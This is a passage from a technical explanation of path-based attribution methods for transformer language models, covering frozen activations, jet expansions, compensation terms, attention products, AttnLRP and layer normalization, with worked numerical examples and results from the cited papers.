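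The choice can even change the sign of a path through one neuron, because at z = −1 the ratio is positive and the derivative is negative. On a path through several neurons, the differences multiply.

ReLU avoids this conflict because it is linear on each side of zero, and only functions with this property can avoid it. If φ(z)/z equals φ′(z), then the derivative of φ(z)/z, which is (zφ′(z) − φ(z))/z², is zero, so φ(z)/z is constant on each side of zero.

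For any activation function with φ(0) = 0, the ratio φ(z)/z is the average of the derivative between 0 and z. Freezing this ratio therefore does for one neuron what the baseline methods in the previous section do for a whole network. It also gives the same result as the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. The ratio is unsuitable for a function such as the sigmoid, which equals 1/2 at zero, because the ratio then grows without limit as z approaches zero.

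The derivative can also reconstruct the output if we add a constant. At z = 1, the terms 3.250 and −2.167 and the constant −0.242 add up to 0.841. Requiring the terms to add up to the output therefore doesn't determine the path weights.

### Linear reconstructions of language models

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied freezing to whole language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The method builds on work by Mohan and colleagues on image-cleaning networks, where removing the biases from a ReLU network allowed the ordinary derivative to reproduce the output. Golden used models whose linear layers have no biases and froze three kinds of factor at their values on one prompt:

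- the attention patterns
- the normalization divisors
- the factor that multiplies the input in each activation function, such as Φ(z) in GELU

Llama 3 multiplies two projections of the input in its MLP layers, and there Golden froze one of the two factors entirely. In software, freezing means telling the program to treat a value as a constant when it computes derivatives. The forward pass doesn't change. (Gemma 3 uses a common approximation to GELU, whose formula in Golden's appendix contains the constant 0.44715. The standard value is 0.044715.)

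After freezing, the model's final vector y is a sum with one matrix for each input token:

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and Jᵢ is the sum over all frozen paths from that token to the output. In Llama 3.2 3B, each Jᵢ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Computing these matrices for an eight-token prompt took about ten seconds.

The sum reproduces the model's output almost perfectly. In the first version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, the relative error was about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers, on models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the later version, it was below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The error shrinks as the numbers become more precise, as expected if rounding is its only source. Without freezing, the ordinary derivatives did not come close to reproducing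 the output.

This reconstruction is exact, but reconstructing a single output is a weak test. For any nonzero vector x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y, and writing it down requires no knowledge of how the model works. Golden's matrices are more informative because they are built from the model's own weights, so the evidence for them is their construction rather than the small reconstruction error.

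The matrices also don't predict what happens when the input changes. Golden states that they become extremely different even a short distance from the original input, and calls the model "pointwise" linear instead of piecewise linear. A ReLU network keeps the same matrix throughout a region, but here each matrix is valid only at one point. Golden sees little need to explore the space between token embeddings, because real inputs are sequences of tokens. However, replacing one token with another is a large move in that space, so the old matrices can't be relied on for the new prompt.

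Golden's main finding is that the matrices have very low rank, so a few directions account for most of what they do. One measure of this is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when a matrix has only one output direction. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading directions matched words such as "bridge", "highway" and "most".

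Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The evidence supports this only for the computation that remains after freezing the attention patterns and gates. The model also uses its input to set those patterns and gates, and the matrices include the resulting values without showing how many directions the model needed to compute them.

Golden also used a matrix from a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" to steer the model on other prompts. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning, but tested only one example on each of three models. A matrix of nearly rank one sends almost every input in the same direction, so the method may work much like adding a fixed vector, which is a common steering technique.

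### Jet expansions

Freezing keeps one multiplier for each neuron. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, instead approximate each nonlinear block with Taylor polynomials, as in their earlier work on jet expansions. A jet of order k is the Taylor polynomial of degree k around a base point a. For a function of one number, it is

Jᵏf(a)(x) = f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + … + f⁽ᵏ⁾(a)(x − a)ᵏ/k!

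Their central lemma concerns a smooth function f whose input is a sum x̄ = x₁ + … + x_N. It uses each term as a base point, with weights wᵢ that are nonnegative and add up to one. Evaluated at x̄, it becomes

f(x̄) = Σᵢ wᵢ Jᵏf(xᵢ)(x̄) + O(rᵏ⁺¹), where r is the largest wᵢ‖xᵢ − x̄‖

To prove the lemma, we write f(x̄) = Σᵢ wᵢ f(x̄), which holds because the weights add up to one. We then replace the i-th copy of f(x̄) with its Taylor polynomial around xᵢ.

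We can apply this to the nonlinear two-block network from the previous section, in which block 2 receives 1 + 0.5 and adds −0.2 · 1.5² = −0.45. With base points 1 and 0.5 and equal weights, the lemma divides block 2's contribution between two paths:

| Order | Path through block 2 only | Path through both blocks | Sum | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.025 | −0.125 | −0.325 |
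| 1 | −0.2 | −0.125 | −0.325 | −0.125 |
| 2 | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.45 | 0 |

With the direct path (1) and the path through block 1 only (0.5), this gives four paths, as in a linear network. At order 1 they add up to 1.175, but the true output is 1.05. In a transformer, a second expansion extends the four paths through the final normalization to the logits.

The remainder vanishes at order 2 because block 2 is a quadratic polynomial, but the split between paths is then meaningless. Each jet equals block 2's entire output, −0.45, so each path's share depends only on the weights. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the paths −0.405 and −0.045, and the total would still be exact. The same happens in linear networks at order 1, where Chen and colleagues note that the remainder is zero for any choice of weights. In linear networks, we can recover the true path terms by regrouping the pieces according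 to where they came from.

For most functions, raising the order does not make the remainder vanish. The error term in the lemma describes what happens as the base points approach x̄, but the network fixes the distance from each base point to x̄, which is the size of the sum of the other terms. A higher order therefore helps only if the Taylor series converges at that distance. For Swish, a smooth activation function equal to z times the sigmoid of z, the series around a diverges at distances greater than √(a² + π²). For ReLU, all derivatives beyond the first are zero wherever they exist, so orders above 1 change nothing. With u = 3, v = −2 and equal weights, the jets around u and v give 1 and 0, so the expansion gives 1/2 instead of the correct value, 1, at every order from 1 up.

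Choosing the weights to suit the input removes this error. Putting all the weight on u gives exactly 1, and Chen and colleagues prove that networks with only ReLU nonlinearities always allow exact first-order expansions of this kind. But the expansion in this example attributes the whole output to u and nothing to v, even though removing v would triple the output.

Chen and colleagues describe their expansions as ways to rewrite a model, not approximations. They define the remainder as whatever the paths leave out, so the paths and the remainder together always reconstruct the output. The paths alone reconstruct it only in special cases. They compared the logits from the paths with the real logits of GPT-2, GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo 2.7B on 100 sentences, using both equal weights and weights fitted to each sentence. The average cosine similarities were mostly between 0.85 and 1. In one example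 with GPT-Neo and fitted weights, the similarity was 0.993, and the most likely token was the same at all eight positions.

Cosine similarity is a lenient measure for this purpose. It doesn't depend on the overall scale of the logits, which determines how confident the model is, and it can be high even when the prediction is wrong. For example, the logits (10, 9) and (9, 10) have different top tokens but a cosine similarity of 0.994.

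Some paths are useful even when the remainder is large. For every token in the vocabulary, Chen and colleagues evaluated the paths that skip the attention layers and go through a single MLP, which showed which next tokens each MLP promotes. Several MLPs in OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B seemed to promote particular word endings, such as "-ing" or "-ly". Removing these MLPs lowered the logits of the corresponding endings by between 0.58 and 14.61. This supports the claim that the MLPs promote those endings, even though such paths account for only a small part of what the model does.

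The full expansion has 2ᴸ paths for L blocks. Dynamic programming can't reduce the work because nonlinear blocks don't distribute over addition, so each path needs its own base point and evaluation. Chen and colleagues therefore expand only selected parts of large models.

### Compensation terms

A simpler way to split an MLP's output is to run the MLP on each term separately and record the difference. A different group, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, did this in GPT-2 small to study paths instead of single components. If X is the residual stream before an attention layer and a₁, …, a₁₂ are the outputs of its heads, then, leaving biases aside,

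MLP(X + Σaₕ) = MLP(X) + Σ MLP(aₕ) + C₁ + C₂

where the compensation terms are

- C₁ = MLP(X + Σaₕ) − MLP(X) − MLP(Σaₕ)
- C₂ = MLP(Σaₕ) − Σ MLP(aₕ)

Substituting these definitions into the first formula makes everything cancel except MLP(X + Σaₕ). The formula would hold for any function, so it contains no information about activation functions.

*Skill Path* splits each layer of the model into 29 components: the unchanged stream, 12 heads, the MLP acting on the stream, the MLP acting on each of the 12 heads, two compensation terms and a bias term. It calls this a complete and lossless linear decomposition. The decomposition is lossless because the components sum to the layer's output, but it is linear only in the sense that it is a sum. Most of the components are nonlinear functions of the input.

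The compensation terms contain the interactions that make path expansion difficult. In the two-block example, the compensation is the cross term of −0.2 that could not be assigned to either route. In GPT-2 small, each MLP receives 13 terms, which can form 8,178 groups of two or more, and two compensation terms combine the interactions of all these groups.

The three approaches divide the same output differently. For ReLU(u + v) with u = 3 and v = −2, they give

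| Method | Term for u | Term for v | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen gate | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| First-order jets with fitted weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation | 3 | 0 | −2 |

Every row adds up to 1. Removing u lowers the output by 1 and removing v raises it by 2, but no row predicts both changes. Deleting the term for u in the last row while keeping the correction would give an output of −2, which ReLU cannot produce.

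This matters because researchers use the components to prune the graph. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that the compensation terms depend on the input and vanish only if an MLP receives at most one term. Pruning rarely goes that far, so the researchers always keep the compensation terms. A head can therefore still affect the output through these terms after its other connections to the MLP are removed. *Skill Path* argues that its decomposition lets researchers ablate one path without disturbing the others. That is true of the redrawn graph, but the original MLP has no separate part that computes MLP(X) and could be removed.

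The evidence for the paths comes from ablation. In the 2024 version, the researchers pruned the graph for each prompt as far as they could without changing the most likely next token. They then looked for paths that appeared often in prompts requiring a skill, such as repeating an earlier sequence, but not in altered prompts that didn't require it. Removing the several hundred paths for a skill left the model's original prediction intact in at most 8% of cases, compared with 18% to 30% after removing 500 random paths. The selected paths therefore matter more than random ones in the pruned graph.

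It is less certain how well the pruned graph represents the model. The graph preserves the top prediction by design, but the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's was about 10 (identical predictions would give 0). The reconstruction is exact only when every layer keeps all 29 components and all their connections, and pruning removed about 69% of the paths.

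## Products of activations in attention and gated layers

An activation function acts on one number at a time, but transformers also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Attention heads multiply queries by keys and attention weights by values, and the gated MLP layers in many current models multiply one projection of the input by another. There is no unique way to divide such a product among the paths that reach it.

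### Counting a product twice

Suppose a network computes q = 2 and k = 3 and outputs their product, 6. The derivative of the output with respect to q is k, so multiplying q by its derivative gives q a score of 2 · 3 = 6. The same calculation gives k a score of 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the output. If the network output q + k instead, the scores would be 2 and 3, which add up to the output, 5.

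Both scores of 6 correctly measure the effect of removing a factor. Setting either q or k to zero lowers the output by 6, because the product becomes zero. But the scores can't both be shares of the same 6, because they add up to 12. We could assign 6 to q and 0 to k, 3 to each, or any other pair that adds up to 6. Choosing a split requires an extra principle, such as treating the two factors alike.

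Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions gives the general rule. A function f is homogeneous of degree n if multiplying every input by t multiplies the output by tⁿ, so that f(tx) = tⁿf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = n f(x)

A ReLU network without biases has degree 1 (for positive t), so its gradient terms add up to its output. For a product of two inputs, which has degree 2, they add up to twice its value, and for a product of three, three times its value. In a sum of homogeneous parts with different degrees, each part's value is multiplied by its own degree. In the toy function eˣ + (x − y)y from the beginning, the product (x − y)y has degree 2 and a value of −2, so it contributes −4. The exponential is not homogeneous and contributes x · eˣ = 2.718, which brings the total to −1.282.

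Layer-wise relevance propagation also has trouble with products of activations. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) shows that passing relevance scores back to both inputs of a layer preserves the total score if the layer adds the inputs, but not if it multiplies them as matrices. Its method therefore rescales the scores afterwards.

### Pairs of paths

A query and a key are both linear functions of the residual stream, which is a sum of earlier outputs. If xᵢ = Σₘ aₘ at the query's position and xⱼ = Σₙ bₙ at the key's position, the attention score is

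sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ (W_Q aₘ) · (W_K bₙ) / √d

Each term has one source on the query side and one on the key side. With single numbers, let the query be 2 = 3 − 1 and the key be 3 = 1 + 2. The four terms are

| | Key source 1 | Key source 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query source 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Query source −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Freezing the key gives the row totals, 9 and −3, and freezing the query gives the column totals, 2 and 4. Gradient times input includes all four totals, so its attributions again sum to 12.

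Elhage and colleagues expand the second-layer attention scores of a two-layer attention-only transformer over pairs of paths, one on the query side and one on the key side. With 12 first-layer heads plus the embedding, each side has 13 sources, which gives 169 pairs. Each term also has to record which token the information on each side came from, so the full expansion is a six-dimensional tensor. It includes how the scores depend on the tokens, which the expansion of the logits leaves out because it holds the attention patterns fixed. For an induction head, the important pair combines the direct path on the query side, which carries the current token, with a path on the key side through the head that records the preceding token.

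### From paths to trees

That expansion still holds the first layer's attention patterns fixed. If they can vary too, each path in a pair runs through a head that itself multiplies a score by a value, so the path splits into several branches and the terms become trees.

A layer that adds the square of its input shows how quickly they multiply. It turns r into r + r², so two such layers turn x into

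(x + x²) + (x + x²)² = x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴

Each tree starts at the output and includes one term at each addition and both factors at each multiplication. The number of trees is the sum of the coefficients, 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. Adding a layer turns T trees into T + T², which gives 42 trees after three layers and 3,263,442 after five. The gradient graph for five layers has only 3⁵ = 243 paths, because a path can pass each layer in three ways, by skipping it or entering either factor of the square.

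The highest degree doubles with each layer, reaching 2ᴸ after L layers. (An attention layer without softmax multiplies a query, a key and a value, so L of them reach degree 3ᴸ.)

Multiplying a path's weight by the input where it starts gives exactly the sum of the values of all the trees that contain the path. At x = 1, for example, the path that skips the first layer and enters the first factor in the second has weight 2, the value of the other factor. That factor is x + x², so the path belongs to two trees, each with value 1. A tree with n leaves contains n paths, so a sum over paths counts it n times. The example's output is 6, but its path sum is 1 · 1 + 2 · 2 + 3 · 2 + 4 · 1 = 15, in agreement with Euler's theorem.

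It is misleading to say that one path contributed a certain amount to the output, because its score is a total for whole trees, and every other path in those trees receives credit for the same amount.

### The inside algorithm

Dynamic programming still works on trees. In parsing, this method is called the inside algorithm. On a network made of additions and multiplications, it works as follows:

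1. Store a value at each input and each constant.
2. At each addition, combine the stored values of the terms with ⊕.
3. At each multiplication, combine the stored values of the factors with ⊗.
4. Return the value stored at the output.

The proof again uses distributivity. A tree for a product consists of one tree for each factor, so multiplying the two factors' totals gives the total over all trees for the product.

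With ordinary addition and multiplication, the inside algorithm is the network's forward pass. Other semirings give other totals over the same trees. Storing 1 at every input and constant counts the trees. Taking absolute values and replacing addition with maximum finds the strongest tree. In the table above, this gives max(3, 1) · max(1, 2) = 6 for the strongest pair, without computing all four products. The pairs of numbers used for path entropy give the entropy over trees.

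A backward pass then gives the total of the trees that use a given node, again by multiplying the node's value by its derivative. This equals the effect of setting the node to zero, provided no tree uses the node more than once. For x² at x = 3, the only tree uses x twice, so the product is 18, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 9.

### Branching programs and arithmetic circuits

Complexity theory has a formal model for each kind of sum. An algebraic branching program is a directed graph with a start and an end, whose edges have labels such as variables or linear functions of them. *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Algebraic Branching Programs and Formulas* (2019) defines its output as the sum, over all paths from start to end, of the product of the labels. If the graph has layers, this sum is a product of matrices, one for each pair of adjacent layers, as *Identity Testing for Constant-Width,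 and Any-Order, Read-Once Oblivious Arithmetic Branching Programs* (2016) explains. An arithmetic circuit is a graph of additions and multiplications in which a multiplication can use any two earlier results.

*VP, VNP and Algebraic Branching Programs over Min-Plus Semirings* (Mittal and Sarma, 2026) states that branching programs are equivalent to skew circuits, in which every multiplication has an input variable as one of its two factors. A path can therefore grow by only one label at a time, while a general circuit can multiply two long partial results. A transformer with frozen attention patterns and no MLP layers fits the skew form, because each layer multiplies the stream by fixed numbers. Multiplying a query by a key does not fit it, because both are results of earlier computation.

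Each edge of a branching program raises the degree by at most one, so computing x to the power 2ᴸ takes a path of at least 2ᴸ edges, while a circuit needs only L squarings. For L = 10, the branching program needs a path of at least 1,024 edges and the circuit needs 10 multiplications.

For polynomials of moderate degree, it is much harder to prove that circuits are more powerful than branching programs. Mittal and Sarma report that Jukna proved this for the semiring that uses minimum and addition, where some polynomials have small circuits but need branching programs whose size grows faster than any polynomial. *An Unconditional Barrier for Proving Multilinear Algebraic Branching Program Lower Bounds* (April 2026) described such a proof over ordinary numbers as still out of reach, even for programs and circuits in which no term contains the same variable twice.

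### Competition between positions

Ehrmuth and Strieker (2026) note in *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits* that arithmetic circuits can compute attention scores over any semiring. But the softmax that follows uses exponentials and division, so it is not a polynomial, and no finite sum over trees reproduces it for all inputs.

Softmax also makes every attention weight depend on every score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises to 2, the first weight falls to 0.42, although its own score has not changed. The derivatives, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) writes out, show this coupling:

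- ∂Aⱼ/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ)
- ∂Aⱼ/∂sₖ = −AⱼAₖ for k ≠ j

Even a complete expansion of one score therefore can't explain why a head attended to that position.

Adding the same constant to every attention score leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Some terms in an expansion of the scores are constants of this kind. If the keys have a bias, for example, its product with a given query is the same at every key position, so it has no effect on the weights even if it is the largest term.

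If we expand the difference between one position's attention score and the average of the others, the terms that are the same for every position cancel. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to look for the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token.

### Freezing or splitting equally

Freezing the attention pattern, as a version of relevance propagation called CP-LRP does, avoids double counting by giving the values all the credit. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) instead gives each of N factors 1/N of the product's score, so if the product of q and k has a score of 6, each receives 3. The paper shows that this share is the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. If we introduce the factors one at a time in random order, the product stays at zero until the last one is added. Each factor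 is last in 1/N of the orders, so its average contribution is 1/N of the score.

For softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient times input and lets a constant term absorb the rest. If Rⱼ is the relevance that arrives at weight Aⱼ, the score sⱼ receives

sⱼ(Rⱼ − Aⱼ Σₖ Rₖ)

Achtibat and colleagues justify the constant term by pointing out that softmax gives every position a weight of 1/N even when all N scores are zero.

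The relevance of a single score depends on the arbitrary constant described above. Suppose two positions have scores of 1 and 0, and their attention weights receive relevance of 1 and 0. The scores then receive relevance of 0.27 and 0. If we add 10 to both scores, they receive 2.96 and −2.69, although the attention pattern doesn't change. When the constant comes from a bias on the keys, its effect cancels before the relevance reaches the tokens, so the problem affects only the scores.

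Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by replacing tokens in order of importance and measuring how the model's output changed. They scored each method by the area between the curves for replacing the least important tokens first and the most important first, so higher is better. When LLaMa 2-7b predicted the next word in Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and gradient times input 0.18. AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP was much smaller, 6.19 to 6.06, in an image model where both used the same noise-reducing rule. Double counting may not be the only reason gradient times input scored so low, because AttnLRP also treats activation functions and normalization differently.

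When we split a product equally between its factors, the shares depend on how we group the multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. The factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if we compute it as (2 · 3) · 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if we compute it as 2 · (3 · 4). Splitting all three at once would give 8 each, and setting any one of them to zero removes all 24.

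You and colleagues also trained a small image classifier that used attention without softmax, where the order of the matrix multiplications does not affect the result. The AttnLRP scores they computed for the two orders nevertheless had a correlation of only 0.79.

They then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT models that classified the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDB). They measured how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores, which are the changes in output when a single token is masked. They also removed tokens cumulatively, much as Achtibat and colleagues had done.

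| Test | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Cumulative removal, SST | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Cumulative removal, IMDB | 6.36 | 6.75 | 3.14 |

Freezing the pattern predicted single removals much better on SST, with most of the improvement coming from the middle and later layers. But the results don't establish that freezing is better in general. On the film reviews, leave-one-out itself ranked tokens for cumulative removal worse than both methods did, likely because of redundancy. If a review expresses the same opinion several times, removing one word changes little, while removing all the relevant words changes the classification. A method that predicts single removals well can therefore rank tokens poorly for cumulative removal.

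### Pairs of features

A product of activations does not have to be divided between its factors if each pair keeps its own term. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses this approach to explain the attention patterns that the team's earlier attribution graphs held fixed. The researchers use sparse autoencoders (layers trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features) to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of interpretable features, a bias and an error term. Multiplying the sums for two positions gives one term for every pair of components, and these terms add up exactly to the attention score. With 50 active features at each position, plus the bias and error term, there would be 52² = 2,704 terms, which the researchers sort by size.

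Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen graphs were useless for many prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt". The frozen graph showed only that the output "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The pair terms showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

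An intervention supported this account. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of a selected set of roughly 3–10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads more than halved the number of heads needed for the same effect. The researchers suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the change.

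The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the color matched, and others did so if it did not. The model did not seem to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

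The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the expansion covers only the attention scores. Researchers still have to inspect other positions by hand to learn why a head did not attend to them. Errors in the autoencoders can also hide part of a score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) likewise divides scores among features and reports how much remains unexplained.

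Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carried each connection between features. In their earlier graphs, a connection could span many layers, and the number of routes through heads grew exponentially with the distance. They avoided this by placing features at every layer. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to one connection, but no connection passes through heads in different layers. However, this change makes connections through MLP layers nonlinear. If they had needed only the total through each head, they could have kept the longer connections, because with frozen attention patterns a forward and a backward recursion give that total without listing the routes.

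### Bilinear MLP layers

The gated MLP layers in many language models compute (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), where σ is a smooth activation function. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) studies the version without σ, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), followed by an output matrix. The only remaining nonlinearity is multiplication, so the layer's output in any chosen direction is a sum over pairs of input coordinates, xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights alone. This formula holds for every input, unlike a frozen path expansion.

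The eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of Q then remove the cross terms:

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

For the product qk, the eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, and the formula becomes

qk = (q + k)²/4 − (q − k)²/4

With q = 2 and k = 3, the terms are 6.25 and −0.25. This division is unique when the eigenvalues are distinct, but it assigns the terms to q + k and q − k rather than to q and k separately. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the division, but stretching the stream does.

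Pearce and colleagues found the same structure in an example they chose by hand from a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories. One output feature became active when a negation such as "not" appeared with a word with negative sentiment, and promoted positive words. The feature's matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so the terms cancel, as they do in the formula above when k = 0. Adding a negation strengthens the positive term. Values computed from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

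They also tested features in three transformers of up to 335 million parameters. For most features, just two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active, but the correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder that supplies the features. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

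Removing σ raises the loss only slightly in small models. With the same amount of data, a bilinear transformer of about 30 million parameters reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the common gated layer. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also removed σ gradually from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept σ.

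The eigenvectors describe only one layer at a time. Two consecutive bilinear layers produce terms of degree 4, whose coefficients form a tensor with four input dimensions instead of a matrix. Such tensors do not generally have an orthogonal decomposition that removes all the cross terms. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues therefore get the output directions from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis again depends on a dataset.

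## Layer normalization

A normalization layer divides a vector by its size, so it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Every path to the output includes this step, because the model normalizes the residual stream just before computing the logits. Researchers can fold the rest of layer normalization into the neighboring weights, but they have to freeze the division or train the model to do without it.

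### What the neighboring weights can absorb

Let u = (x − μ)/σ be the centered and divided vector, and suppose the next operation multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Then

W(γ ⊙ u + β) + b = (W diag(γ))u + (Wβ + b)

where diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal. Using W diag(γ) as the new matrix and Wβ + b as the new bias eliminates γ and β.

Subtracting the mean from a vector with d entries is the same as multiplying the vector by the fixed matrix C = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a vector of ones. The stream is a sum of outputs, so centering each output also centers the stream. We can therefore replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream with CW_out, and center the embeddings and biases too. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses these steps to rewrite layer normalization as RMSNorm with no learned parameters.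 These steps apply to models that normalize only the copy of the stream that each layer reads.

The only remaining problem is the division, because the divisor in layer normalization changes with every token and prompt. Batch normalization, which is common in image networks, avoids this by dividing by a fixed average once training is over. Elhage and colleagues point out that layer normalization's divisor is still a single number, so it only rescales a path's term. But the term for a path through one head is divided twice (by the head's divisor and the final one), and the term for a path through two heads is divided three times. They warn that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

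### Why gradient times input gives zero

The vector x = (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing x by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). RMSNorm also multiplies the result by √d, a constant that the next matrix can absorb. Doubling x to (6, 8) gives the same output, because the division removes all information about length.

In symbols, n(tx) = n(x) for every positive t, so n is homogeneous of degree 0, and Euler's theorem gives

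Jx = 0

where J is the Jacobian of n. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, use the same argument to prove that the gradient of any loss at the final stream is perpendicular to the stream.

The Jacobian is J = (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)/‖x‖, which for x = (3, 4) is

| | Derivative in x₁ | Derivative in x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First output | 0.128 | −0.096 |
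| Second output | −0.096 | 0.072 |

Multiplying the first row by (3, 4) gives 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, and multiplying the second gives −0.288 + 0.288 = 0. Every derivative is exact, but for the first output, which is 0.6, gradient times input gives attributions of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0.

In practice, the small constant ε in the denominator prevents the total from being exactly zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the fraction of the total score that survives a normalization layer is

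1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x))

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this is about 0.001%.

The result applies to every logit of a transformer. If we multiply each component's output by the logit's gradient at the final residual stream, the products add up to practically zero whether the logit is 20 or −20, so they can't be shares of the logit.

### Freezing the denominator

If we hold the denominator at 5, the two parts of x contribute (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), which add up to the output.

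Ali and colleagues justify freezing by conservation, the requirement that the input scores add up to the output. They found that conservation fails in transformers at attention heads and layer normalization, so they froze the attention patterns and the layer-normalization denominators. This is the method called CP-LRP in the discussion of attention. In one model, a handwritten-digit classifier, the totals from ordinary gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the output. After freezing, the totals followed the output closely, with small gaps that they attribute to biases.

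They also tested the scores by changing the input. One test added words to an empty sentence, starting with the highest scores, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The other removed the words with the smallest scores first and measured how much the output changed. On a set of film-review sentences, the results were

| Frozen parts | Adding words (higher is better) | Removing words (lower is better) |
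| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Attention patterns | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| Denominators | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 |

Freezing only the denominators beat freezing only the attention patterns in both tests on all nine datasets, which included tweets, dialogue and molecules.

These results support freezing better than the conservation argument does, because other divisions, such as Shapley values, are also conservative. Shapley values average each part's effect on the output over the two orders in which the parts of x can be added, counting the output as zero when neither is present. For the first output, 0.6, the first part raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and from 0 to 0.6 if it is added second, an average of 0.8. The second part leaves the output at 0 if it is added first and lowers it from 1 to 0.6 if it is added second, an average of −0.2. These values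 also add up to 0.6, but the second part gets a negative score because it lengthens the vector, while freezing gives it zero.

The difference matters when we remove part of x. Without its second part, x is (3, 0) and the output is (1, 0), whereas the frozen terms give (0.6, 0).

| Change | True effect on the output | Frozen denominator | Derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise x₂ from 4 to 4.1 | (−0.0095, 0.0070) | (0, 0.0200) | (−0.0096, 0.0072) |
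| Remove x₂ | (0.4, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (0.384, −0.288) |

The derivative is accurate for the small change. Freezing the denominator gives the correct effect of the removal on the second output but misses its effect on the first.

### Effects that act through the norm

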